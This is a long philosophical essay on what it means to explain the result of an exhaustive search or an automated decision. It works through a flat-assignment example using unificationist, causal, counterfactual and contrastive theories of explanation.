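| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row take 256 bits to describe. The first step is to notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. With random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now takes only log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total, including the bit for the gate, is about 107.25 bits. This explanation is short and helpful, but it doesn't prove that every output is TRUE, because an OR gate can still output FALSE.

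Next, at 15 pairs of corresponding places in the two halves, the two places either always match or always differ in whether they have a NOT gate, depending on the layer. Stating this takes 15 bits and saves barely more. It helps much only when combined with the last observation, which takes seven bits, one for each pair of AND and OR gates. The bottom half is then the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B". The final gate therefore outputs "something or its opposite", which is always TRUE. Nothing surprising remains, and the total is 23 bits.

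The same accounting applies roughly to the earlier examples. If divisibility by 37 were a matter of chance, each calculator number would have one chance in 37, and sixteen successes would amount to about 83 bits. The equal steps on the keypad account for all of them. Gowers's estimate of one in several thousand for the digits of *e* is only about 12 bits, and less if one allows for other patterns people might have noticed, so an explanation of those digits would have to be very simple to be worth having.

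ARC also considers a neural network that has memorised a set of facts, and asks whether a lookup table, a plain list of inputs and outputs, explains what the network does. If the network has generalised, an explanation that uses this may have a lower total surprise. If no explanation does better, the lookup table is good enough. This position falls between the two views of exhaustive search. Baker would say that a fact with only a case-by-case proof has no explanation of the whole, while ARC accepts the list when nothing shorter exists. But anyone who offers the list implicitly claims that no better pattern exists, which is hard to establish. The claim is safe for the circuit because its author built the bottom half by negating a random top half, and so knew that further structure was unlikely.

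### Whether unification is only economy

Facts, patterns and bits are all measures of how compactly people can state what they know, and critics object that compactness is not the same as explanation. In exhaustive search, for example, the single pattern "list the options, score each one and take the best" yields Ana's flat, a hospital's rota and a driver's detour. By a simple count of patterns, it should explain all three extremely well, yet people who ask for a reason object to exactly this answer. Kitcher can reply that good patterns must also be stringent, and that this one isn't because it would have fitted any winner. But then the number of patterns isn't all that matters. D'Alessandro reports that the philosopher Jamie Tappenden, who is sympathetic to unification, also concludes that the patterns must be deep or fruitful, and that counting them won't show which ones are.

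The direction of explanation is also a problem for counting. Barnes (1992) argues that Kitcher's theory can't account for this direction, a problem much like that of the flagpole and its shadow. The housing office can derive its six totals from the nine scores. It can also start from the total of 20 and the other eight scores, recover Ben's 8 for flat 1, and then derive the remaining five totals. Both routes start from nine numbers, take six calculations and end with the same facts, so counting gives no reason to say that Ben's score helps explain the total rather than the reverse.

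Kitcher has an answer in some other cases, because the explanatory direction of inference is often the one that generalises. His own example is from algebra, but chess endings also illustrate this. The values of the positions a player can move to always determine the value of the present position. The reverse inference works when Black is lost, since every move must then lose. But if Black can escape, the value of the present position isn't enough to identify which move escapes.

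Surprise accounting can also miss what a questioner wants to know. By one natural count, the fact that a particular one of six assignments wins carries log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6, bits of surprise. The comparison with Cleo could hardly remove more surprise than it adds, even though Ana learns something from it that she doesn't learn from the six totals.

These objections are convincing against the idea that explaining is just economising. They are much weaker against the original complaint about case-by-case proofs, which was that they lack a common reason, not that they are long. The equal steps on the keypad explain why the calculator numbers are divisible by 37, because all sixteen numbers have these steps and the divisibility follows from them. The proof is short because the numbers share this reason. Ana's common reason works the same way, and from it she can tell that any assignment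 that keeps Ben out of flat 1 will fall at least 3 points short, wherever the others go.

Her common reason still uses all nine scores, though they did not all matter equally. Ben's score for flat 3 was 3, but Ana would still have got flat 2 if it had been anything from 0 to 5.

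## The view that an explanation must say what made the difference

On the third view, an explanation should give Ana only the facts that the result depended on. The view grew out of theories of causation, so it applies more easily to the running of a program than to the arithmetic that makes one assignment best.

### Causes as things one could change

Wesley Salmon catalogued the objections to the deductive model and wanted to replace it with an account of causal processes. His 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* defines a causal process as one that can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall stays scratched as it drives on, but its shadow returns to its old shape after being bent by a kerb. On his account, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it and the places where they met and altered one another. Woodward, in *The Causal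 Mechanical Model of Explanation*, called the book the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's.

Tracing a process doesn't show which of its features mattered. A chalked cue passes both momentum and a little chalk to a billiard ball, and the ball may pass both to a second ball, but only the momentum explains why the second ball moves. Similarly, a trace of the housing office's computer would include every voltage in the processor and the heat each one produced, without singling out Ben's scores.

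James Woodward's account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), starts from interventions, which change one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. The factor is a cause if some intervention on it would change the outcome, and a good explanation lets its reader work out what would have happened if things had been different. Wiping off the chalk would not change the outcome, so the chalk is not part of the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such theories as treating causes as handles for manipulating effects. Replaying an AI agent's run under altered conditions relies on the same idea.

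Interventions also distinguish cause from effect, which deduction alone couldn't do in the flagpole example. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by waiting until noon doesn't change the pole. Likewise, Ben's score and the total of 20 can each be calculated from the other. Changing the score changes the total, but overwriting the total in the computer's memory leaves the score in the file at 8. Chockler and Halpern (2024) make this point about equations in general in *Explaining Image Classifiers*. When *X* = *U* + *Y* describes how *X* gets its value, it doesn't follow that *Y* gets its value from *X* − *U*.

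### What counts as an actual cause

Woodward's test shows what can affect what. Deciding what caused one particular outcome takes a further definition, and the one that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern apply to AI goes back to work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. It assumes a model made of variables and of equations that determine their values. In its current, modified version, a set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

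1. The facts and the outcome both hold.
2. Had the variables in the set taken certain other values, the outcome would not have occurred. The test may hold some further variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

If the test holds nothing else fixed, condition 2 requires only that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. Chockler and Halpern use a well-known example to show that this requirement can miss a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit it. If we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause.

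Such cases are common in pruned searches. The housing program that pruned its options discarded 3-2-1 because no assignment with Ana in flat 3 could total more than 19. If it had not calculated that ceiling, it would have calculated the assignment's total, 15, and discarded the assignment anyway. The ceiling corresponds to Suzy's rock, and the sum the program never did corresponds to Billy's. The definition therefore gives the right answer to the process question, whereas under a plain but-for test the ceiling would count as having made no difference.

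On Halpern's definition, an explanation must cite a cause, and the facts it gives must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. Suppose three people may vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If two of them vote, neither vote is a but-for cause of the win, but each is part of a cause and each guarantees the win, so either vote explains it.

For Ana, the situations to consider are all the tables of scores from 0 to 10 that the office could have had. Seven of the nine scores together guarantee that she gets flat 2, and all seven are needed. The other two, Ana's and Cleo's scores for flat 1, could have been anything in that range. To explain what ensured the result, the office would therefore have to give most of the table, but it could leave out the 9 on which Ana bases her complaint.

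Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show a similar gap. Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, describes ReX, a tool by Chockler's team that feeds a classifier many altered copies of a picture and estimates how responsible each pixel is for the label. ReX then keeps just enough of the most responsible pixels to reproduce the label. For a peacock, these might be the pixels of the tail. The set can be small because it only has to produce the same label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a sufficient set of pixels gave a confidence of only 0.04, and an explanation that met the strictest standard of completeness needed 82 per cent of the image.

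Chockler and Halpern's brain scan example is the closest to exhaustive search. "No tumour" is a claim that something is absent everywhere, much like "no assignment beats 20". A radiologist can defend it by pointing to the most suspicious regions and explaining why none of them is a tumour. The office could likewise show Ana the runner-up, 3-1-2, and explain why it falls short by 2. Chockler and Halpern also suggest a net of healthy pixels, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest possible tumour, to rule out a tumour in every location at once. The ceiling of 19 similarly rules out a whole group of assignments at once.

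### Counterfactual explanations and Ana's scores

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the view its most practical form. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In the paper's example, a lender turned down a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. More generally, a program returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what philosophers call the closest possible world. The explanation need not describe the program's inner workings. It is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted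 information of this kind as a possible way of explaining automated decisions.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) distinguishes asking what would need to change from asking why the program decided as it did. An interventionist would reject this distinction because, on Woodward's account, knowing what would have changed an outcome is a large part of knowing why it happened. Ana's case supports both the distinction and the interventionist's objection to it.

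The obvious way to get her flat 1 is to raise the 9 she gave it. Each assignment that gives her flat 1 would then total her new score plus 8. A score of 12 would produce a tie at 20, and she would be sure of the flat only above 12. It is therefore true that she would have got flat 1 if she had given it 13, but this is no use to her because the scale stops at 10.

She does better by lowering her other scores. If her scores had been only 4 for flat 2 and 3 for flat 3, the best total would have been 17, and both assignments that reach it give her flat 1. But the flats haven't changed, so she can act on this advice only by persuading the office that flats 2 and 3 suit her less well than they do. If she succeeds, the assignment is worth 3 points less by the true scores. It can also backfire, because if she lowers only the score for flat 2, to 4, the program returns 3-1-2 and she gets flat 3.

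The next table gives the effect on Ana of changing one score and leaving the other eight alone.

| Score | Now | Changed to | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, flat 1 | 9 | anything from 0 to 10 | flat 2 |
| Ana, flat 2 | 8 | 5 or less | flat 3 |
| Ana, flat 3 | 5 | 8 or more | flat 3 |
| Ben, flat 1 | 8 | 5 or less | flat 1 or 2 (tie) |
| Ben, flat 2 | 4 | 8 or more | flat 1 |
| Ben, flat 3 | 3 | 6 or more | flat 1 or 2 (tie) |
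| Cleo, flat 1 | 6 | anything from 0 to 10 | flat 2 |
| Cleo, flat 2 | 5 | 8 or more | flat 3 |
| Cleo, flat 3 | 4 | 1 or less | flat 3 |

Only one of the nine changes is certain to give her flat 1. If Ben's score for flat 2, which she doesn't want, had been 8 instead of 4, he would have taken it and left flat 1 to her. No change to the table totalling fewer than four points would guarantee her flat 1.

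A counterfactual explanation for a loan applicant is usually about the applicant's own file. But when people compete for the same flats, organs or school places, facts about the others are much of what made the difference to any one person. Ana can't change those facts, and the office may not be free to disclose them. Mattioli and colleagues report that McDonnell, drawing lessons from philosophy for explainable AI, recommends interventions that people can act on. That is sensible for advice, but an office that followed it here would leave out the facts about other applicants, which are the most informative thing it could tell her.

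### Changing the data, the objective or the search space

So far only the data have changed. Changing the data shows how the best assignment depends on the scores, which answers the optimality question. It can also answer the process question if a typing error in the file affected the result.

Changing the objective bears on the justification question. If the office had given first choice to whoever had the highest score in the table, Ana would have got flat 1. That doesn't help explain why 2-1-3 has the highest total, but it shows that choosing to maximize the total made a difference to her, so the office has to defend that choice.

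Changes to the search space can serve either purpose. If a fault had made the program skip 2-1-3, it would have printed 3-1-2, which is relevant to the process question. If the office had a rule reserving flat 1 for the person it suits best, every permitted assignment would have given it to Ana, which raises the question of why there is no such rule. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) describes the opposite approach, which is to find rules to loosen.

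Research on optimisation problems has mostly dealt with changes to the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) considers an engineer who is surprised by the optimal plan, and looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would bring the plan in line with what the engineer expected. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) takes an example from the World Food Programme, which uses optimisation to choose the cheapest food basket that meets nutritional needs. A supplier whose product is not in the basket wants to know how far she would have to cut her price. The counterfactual is good advice here because she can change her price, and a lower price also benefits the buyer.

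Kurtz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of counterfactual, and all three occur in Ana's case. A *weak* one makes the desired result one of the best, and a *strong* one makes every best result a desired one. Lowering Ben's score for flat 1 to 5 is weak, because Ana might lose the tie. Lowering it further would not make the counterfactual strong, because Cleo could take flat 1 while Ana stayed in flat 2, which also totals 17. They also show that there may be no smallest change. If the office allowed fractions and a longer scale, any score above 12 would secure flat 1 for Ana, and there would always be a smaller score that also worked.

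A *relative* counterfactual requires only that the desired result come within a fixed factor of the present optimum. If the office would accept a 15 per cent loss, from 20 to 17, Ana could have flat 1 with no change to anyone's scores. For many purposes this may be the most useful thing to tell her, because it shows how much the office would lose by granting her request. Relative counterfactuals are also much easier to compute for large linear problems, taking about as long as solving the original problem.

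The other two kinds can be harder to find than the decision itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) study problems whose answers must be whole numbers, such as which patients get an earlier operation or where to put depots for disaster relief. They prove that even if only one constraint can change, deciding whether a counterfactual exists is complete for a class called Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. Roughly, this means that even a computer able to solve any ordinary integer optimization problem in one step would, as far as anyone knows, still face a hard search. Their methods found the best counterfactuals for small packing problems of up to 40 items within a few hours. This is a problem for anyone who hoped counterfactuals would avoid exhaustive search, because the reason a change is the smallest is that every smaller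 change failed.

### Nobody can change the arithmetic

The main objection to the view is that the optimality question has a mathematical answer. Someone could have entered a different score, but no intervention could have made 8 + 8 + 4 less than 17. If explaining means saying what an intervention would have changed, the arithmetic seems to explain nothing, even though it is part of why 2-1-3 is best.

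One reply is to reason about the impossible case anyway. This does not help on David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, which counts any counterfactual with an impossible supposition as true. "If 20 had been less than 17, Ana would have got flat 1" would be true, and so would the same sentence with flat 3. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have proposed changing a mathematical fact in imagination and keeping as much of the rest as possible. It is hard to see how to do this for Ana, because if 20 were less than 17, something about 18 and 19 would also have to change, and nothing in her case determines what.

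Another reply is to apply the account only to the process question and leave the optimality question to non-causal explanations of the kind Kasirzadeh defends. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, accept that if some answers to why-questions are not causal, a better theory of causation provides only part of a theory of explanation.

This may give up too much. Woodward allowed in 2003 that an explanation can show what a result depends on even where it makes no sense to talk of intervening. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space. Ana's case needs less than that, because she is asking why 2-1-3 is best for these scores, and the scores could have been different while arithmetic stayed the same. The table of single changes shows a good part of the reason without supposing anything impossible.

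The view is less helpful when there are fewer data to vary. In the chess ending with Black's king on c8 and White's pieces on c6 and g7, one can at least imagine a piece on a different square. If the queen had been on d8, Black would have captured it and drawn, but that hardly explains why both of Black's moves lose with the queen on g7. The four-colour theorem has no data to vary, so anyone who wants to know why four colours are enough needs another kind of explanation.

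### How many counterfactuals fit one decision

Even where data are plentiful, a decision rarely has just one counterfactual. Ana could get flat 1 if her two other scores fell by six points in total. She could also get it if her score for flat 1 rose to 10 and the others fell to 5 and 4, a total change of five points spread over three scores. Which change is smaller depends on whether one counts points or scores. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the comparison is harder for loans, because income and years in a job are not on comparable scales and somebody has to decide how much of one equals how much of the other.

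Whoever makes that choice can influence what people learn. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten algorithms on a single credit decision and got widely varying counterfactuals. By switching algorithms, a lender could get any feature into the explanation. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells Alice that she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob's statement is true, and it would even count as "fair" under a definition recorded in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which requires only that a counterfactual not refer to protected features.

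Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch Bob, using census data and a standard program for generating counterfactuals. Bob claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with access to his code found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and 8 in the first hundred. Random variation also made the selection harder to detect. The researchers paired 100 restricted runs with 100 unrestricted ones, and in 25 pairs the restricted run changed fewer features on average. An exhaustive search for counterfactuals would remove that randomness, but Bob could still choose the measure.

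A true counterfactual may also mislead people about what will happen if they act on it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that advises an applicant with $4,000 in her account to save until she has $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older by then won't matter. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false. They prove that a counterfactual gives no information about the model's general behavior if there is no region, around either the counterfactual or the original case, in which it stays valid. They propose adding a card that states the limits. In their example, a rejected applicant should raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and the advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a checking account.

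The smallest changes tend to be the most fragile, because they barely cross the decision threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes this about models that a lender retrains, and Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, considers lenders who could have chosen any of several equally accurate models. A change that works under one model may fail under another, and sometimes no feasible change works under all of them.

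The housing office adds up the scores the same way each time, so it has no rival models, but its applicants change. Suppose Ana does lower her scores for flats 2 and 3 to 4 and 3, and in the next round Ben's score for flat 1 is 10. The best total is then 18, and both assignments that reach it give flat 1 to Ben. To be honest with Ana, the office would have to state on her card that the advice depends on who else applies.

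Some of this variety is harmless. The changes that would have put Ana in flat 3 are as real as those that would have given her flat 1, and together they describe how the result depends on the table. But she didn't ask how to get flat 3, so an officer who knows which flat she had in mind can leave those changes out.

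## The view that an explanation must answer the question asked

When Ana asks why she got flat 2, she probably means "rather than flat 1". On the fourth view, an explanation is an answer to a question, and nobody can judge the answer without knowing which alternative the questioner has in mind and what kind of reason she wants. The office could use the six totals to answer many questions about the flats, but on this view the totals don't yet explain anything to Ana.

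### The parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). One of his examples is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This can mean why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit.

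Van Fraassen writes a why-question as *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩:

- The *topic*, *P*, is the statement that the questioner wants explained, such as "Ana got flat 2".
- The *contrast class*, *X*, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Ana's contains "Ana got flat 1" and "Ana got flat 2". An alternative that did not come true is a *foil*, the term used in *Explanation's Many Contrasts*.
- The *relevance relation*, *R*, determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

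A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". It requires *P* and *A* to be true, the rest of *X* to be false, and *A* to be the kind of reason that *R* specifies.

The relevance relation accounts for a common kind of misunderstanding. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This answer is cheeky if the father wanted to hear that they are expecting company, but helpful if they are rewiring the house. Similarly, Ana's process, optimality and justification questions can share a topic and a foil but need different kinds of reason.

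Some why-questions should be rejected rather than answered. Paresis is a disease that strikes a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis and nobody else. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If every member of his country club had untreated syphilis, and she asks why he got paresis and the other members didn't, there is no answer. A tie in a search can also leave a why-question without an answer. If Ben had scored 5 for flat 1 instead of 8, four assignments would have tied at 17, two with Ana in flat 1 and two with her in flat 2. The scores would not have favoured flat 2 over flat 1, and the office could only have told Ana how the program breaks ties.

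Van Fraassen thinks explanation would depend on context even for an omniscient being. People who regard the search as its own explanation might object that context matters only because humans can take in so little, and that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation. He argues that such a being would never ask why anything happened if it had no particular interests, and that if it had interests, its questions would depend on context as much as ours do. It would always have the information needed to answer them, but he thinks information is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else.

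### Flat 2 rather than flat 1

The office can answer Ana in one sentence: "You would gain 1 point by moving to flat 1, but Ben and Cleo would lose 4 between them." Ben and Cleo now have 12 points between them (8 + 4). If Ana had flat 1, they would have 8 whichever way they divided the other two flats (4 + 4 or 3 + 5), so the total for all three would drop from 20 to 17.

The facts an explanation needs depend on the foil. If Ana had asked why she didn't get flat 3, the office would have said that she would lose 3 points there and Cleo would gain only 1. It wouldn't have mentioned Ben, because he would keep flat 1.

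Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other possible answers. Since the questioner already knows that the topic is true, he sets that knowledge aside when testing whether an answer favours it, and relies on general theory and a selection of other facts. He offers no rule for choosing these facts, and says he is less confident about this part of his theory. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. Suppose that ten outcomes out of a thousand each have a probability of 9.9 per cent, and that an answer lowers one of them to 9 per cent and leaves each of the other 999 at about 0.1 per cent. That outcome is now slightly less likely than before, but much more likely than any of its rivals.

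An answer rates highest when it implies the topic and rules out the foils. The reply to Ana does both, because anyone who reads it and knows that the office maximizes the total can infer that she won't be in flat 1. But "because 2-1-3 has the highest total" also does both, which is awkward for the view. Whether it is a good answer depends on what Ana already knows. It would correct her mistake if she thought that the office drew lots, but it tells her nothing new if she knows about the totals and wants to learn what puts flat 2 ahead. So on this view, "every alternative scored lower" can explain a decision to some people but not to others.

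The short answer also depends on a search, since the foil shortens the reply much more than the work behind it. The office can truthfully say "cost Ben and Cleo 4" only because it has checked both ways of housing them with Ana in flat 1. With ten applicants, there would be 362,880 ways to house the other nine, and a program would have to compare them or rule them out before the office could tell Ana how much the others would lose if it granted her request.

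It also leaves room for a misleading reply. If Ana asks about flat 3, the office could compare her present assignment with 3-2-1, which totals 15, and say that her request would lower the total by 5 points. But 3-1-2 also gives her flat 3 and totals 18, which is only 2 points lower. A fair answer compares the result with the best version of the foil, and Ana can't tell from the reply alone whether the office has done so.

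There is some doubt about how much the contrast adds to a theory of explanation. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that "Why *P*?" and "Why *P* rather than *Q*?", properly understood, can have equivalent readings. A defender of the deductive model could then explain the contrast by deducing "Ana got flat 2 and not flat 1" from the scores. The foil would narrow what the office has to explain, but it would not determine what counts as an explanation.

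### Reasons and explanations

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) apply a similar view to automated decisions. They distinguish reasons and causes, which hold whether or not anyone understands them, from explanations, which have to help a particular listener understand. If a bank tells an applicant that the algorithm's output was "no", it gives a reason for the refusal. Besold and Uckelman compare this to telling a child "because I said so" when she asks why she can't have more candy.

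Their main example is a red car, which can be red for five reasons at once: it reflects light of certain wavelengths, someone painted it red, nobody painted it blue, red is its owner's favourite colour, and the dealer had only red cars left. The wavelengths would explain the colour in a physics lesson, and the absence of blue paint would explain it in a workshop that was supposed to paint red cars blue.

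Besold and Uckelman count a reason as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the listener to act in a more informed way. It need only be approximately true. They cite the successive twentieth-century models of the atom, which explained more and more although later models replaced them. Stories in which a god causes thunder can be relevant and can even guide action, since a believer can decide whether to offer a sacrifice, but they are poor explanations because they are so far from the truth.

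Accepting approximate truth makes sense for physics, and for a neural network that nobody can describe both briefly and exactly. It is harder to justify for Ana, whose question has a short answer that is exactly true. An officer might prefer to say that Ben had the stronger claim to flat 1. That sounds roughly right, since Ben loses more than Ana does by moving out of it, but it wrongly suggests that the flat suits him better than it suits Ana, whose score for it is higher.

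Besold and Uckelman also require *epistemic satisfaction*, meaning that the listener must feel that her search for an explanation is over. They infer that nobody can determine for someone else whether something is an explanation, and that no single output is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone. An office that writes to thousands of applicants would find this requirement difficult to apply because it can't know what each of them is wondering, although it can let them ask.

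Research suggests that when people explain things to one another, they often include a foil, an alternative that didn't happen, even if only by implication. Tim Miller's survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences concluded that people typically want to know why one thing happened instead of another. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes his advice to designers of AI systems: explanations should be conversational, contrastive and useful. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite experiments showing that learners' goals determine what counts as a good explanation. They add that explaining something a listener already understands can wrongly suggest to her that she doesn't. For example, if an office sends Ana a paragraph on how addition works, she might think she has misunderstood something.

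People often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. Mattioli and colleagues point out that "Why *x* rather than *y*?" can have a purely factual answer, whereas a counterfactual explanation always describes a hypothetical case. The distinction is less clear in optimisation, because the office has to consider an assignment it didn't make. But for a contrastive explanation, the office keeps the scores as they are and works out what would be lost by assigning flat 1, whereas for a counterfactual one it changes the scores until flat 1 wins.

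### Proposing another plan to the planner

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program chooses a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, usually at the lowest cost. It has a standard method for answering contrastive questions. Suppose that a van has to deliver furniture to all three flats. From the depot, it takes 10 minutes to reach flat 1, 12 to reach flat 2 and 18 to reach flat 3. Flats 1 and 2 are 10 minutes apart, flats 2 and 3 are 8 minutes apart, and flats 1 and 3 are 15 minutes apart. Ignoring the time for unloading, the method works as follows:

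1. The planner finds the quickest route, which visits flats 1, 2 and 3 in that order and takes 28 minutes.
2. Ana asks why the van goes to Ben's flat before hers. Her foil is any route that reaches flat 2 before flat 1.
3. The system adds this requirement to the planning problem as a constraint and leaves everything else alone.
4. The planner solves the new problem. The best route now visits flats 2, 3 and 1 and takes 35 minutes.
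5. The system compares the plans. Ana's furniture would arrive 8 minutes earlier, but Ben's would arrive 25 minutes later and the round would take 7 minutes longer.

Ana can then propose another foil, for example that the van should also reach Ben within 25 minutes. By repeating this, she learns which requirements make the route much worse and which barely affect it. If no route meets her requirement, the system has to report this and, ideally, identify the constraints responsible.

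Benjamin Krarup and colleagues developed this approach in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). In a user study, they collected the questions people asked about plans and found that most were contrastive. They sorted the questions into types and worked out how to turn each type into constraints. The study is more direct evidence than Miller's survey because its participants asked about a program's plans rather than another person's behaviour.

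The method works best when the planner searches exhaustively. Adding a constraint can only remove options, so the best plan that meets it can never beat the best plan overall, and the comparison always shows how much worse the foil is, if at all. Many practical planners settle for a plan that is good enough, and the foil may then be better than that plan. The housing officer who worked by guesswork reached a total of 17, with Ben in flat 3. If Ben had asked why he didn't get flat 1, a search for the best assignment that gave it to him would have found the total of 20. His question would have exposed a mistake, which may be at least as useful as getting an explanation.

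### Whether anything can explain anything

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argue that a theory built on the questioner's interests is far too permissive. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of the year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer is a true description of the positions of the stars and planets, from which an astrologer can derive the date. They conclude that unless something limits the relevance relation, any truth can explain any other.

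The housing office could exploit the same gap. Suppose Ana was born on the second of the month, and the office tells her this is why she got flat 2 and not flat 1. If the relevance relation is "matches the number of the flat", the reply is true, it is relevant by definition, and it favours flat 2.

The objection is a dilemma. If van Fraassen doesn't restrict the relevance relation, anything can count as an explanation. If he does, he has to admit that theories can have an objective explanatory merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies.

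Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply on van Fraassen's behalf, drawing on work by Alan Richardson. They quote his restriction that no factor is relevant to an explanation unless it is scientifically relevant. Context only selects among the factors that accepted science allows, so he would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon would. On the other half of the dilemma, Lloyd and Anderson argue that anyone who believes in objective relevance still has to consult current science to find out what is relevant. The two sides would accept and reject the same explanations and differ only about metaphysics. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context, and adds that one can accept the pragmatic account without giving up a realist view of science.

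This reply is quite strong for exhaustive search, where the relevant facts are even easier to identify than in science. The housing program takes in nine scores and one rule about who can have what. It doesn't use Ana's birthday, so her birthday can't help explain why 2-1-3 is best, regardless of what she or the office finds interesting. But the reply also makes the view less ambitious. If the scores and the objective determine what is relevant, then the questioner only chooses among facts the result already depends on, and we need one of the other views to explain what that dependence is.

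The justification question has no such list of inputs. Ana may think the time she has spent waiting for a home should count, and the office may think it shouldn't. Neither can appeal to the program, because they disagree about what its objective should be.

A person also needs good grounds to reject a question. Lloyd and Anderson describe a man who believes, on the word of a tarot reader, that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. He has no scientific ground for ruling smoking out, so he can't properly reject a question that treats it as relevant. The same applies to someone with no scientific ground for ruling out the stars. If the office had never told Ana what its program takes into account, she would similarly have no good ground for rejecting the story about her birthday.

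### Reasons that contain nothing

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment conducted at a university photocopier. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The table gives the proportion who agreed.

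| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a larger favour. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports Langer's interpretation that people consider the content of an explanation carefully only if something prompts them to. But the experiment measured whether people gave way, and somebody can let a stranger go first without thinking that "I have to make copies" explains anything.

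In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with a prototype program that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received real explanations, empty ones or none. People who received empty explanations reported levels of trust similar to those of people who received real ones, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) cites other evidence that people can trust meaningless explanations, and argues that presenting text as an explanation when it isn't one is a manipulative design, or "dark pattern".

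People judge explanations better when they can compare responses. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a language model's response whatever type of explanation came with it. When they ranked several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations counted against a response. Knowledge of the subject also matters. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which people who knew little about the subject did barely better or worse at a task when AI decisions were explained to them, and others in which people accepted a program's advice without an explanation.

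These results are a problem for anyone who measures explanations by asking people whether they are satisfied, but less so for the pragmatist, who can reply that being satisfied with an answer doesn't make it a good one. Besold and Uckelman treat satisfaction as necessary but not sufficient. Van Fraassen's theory can even explain what is wrong with the reason given at the photocopier. Everybody who uses the machine has copies to make, so the reason doesn't favour letting this person go first over anyone else. It fails in the same way as citing untreated syphilis to a mother who asked about the other members of the club.

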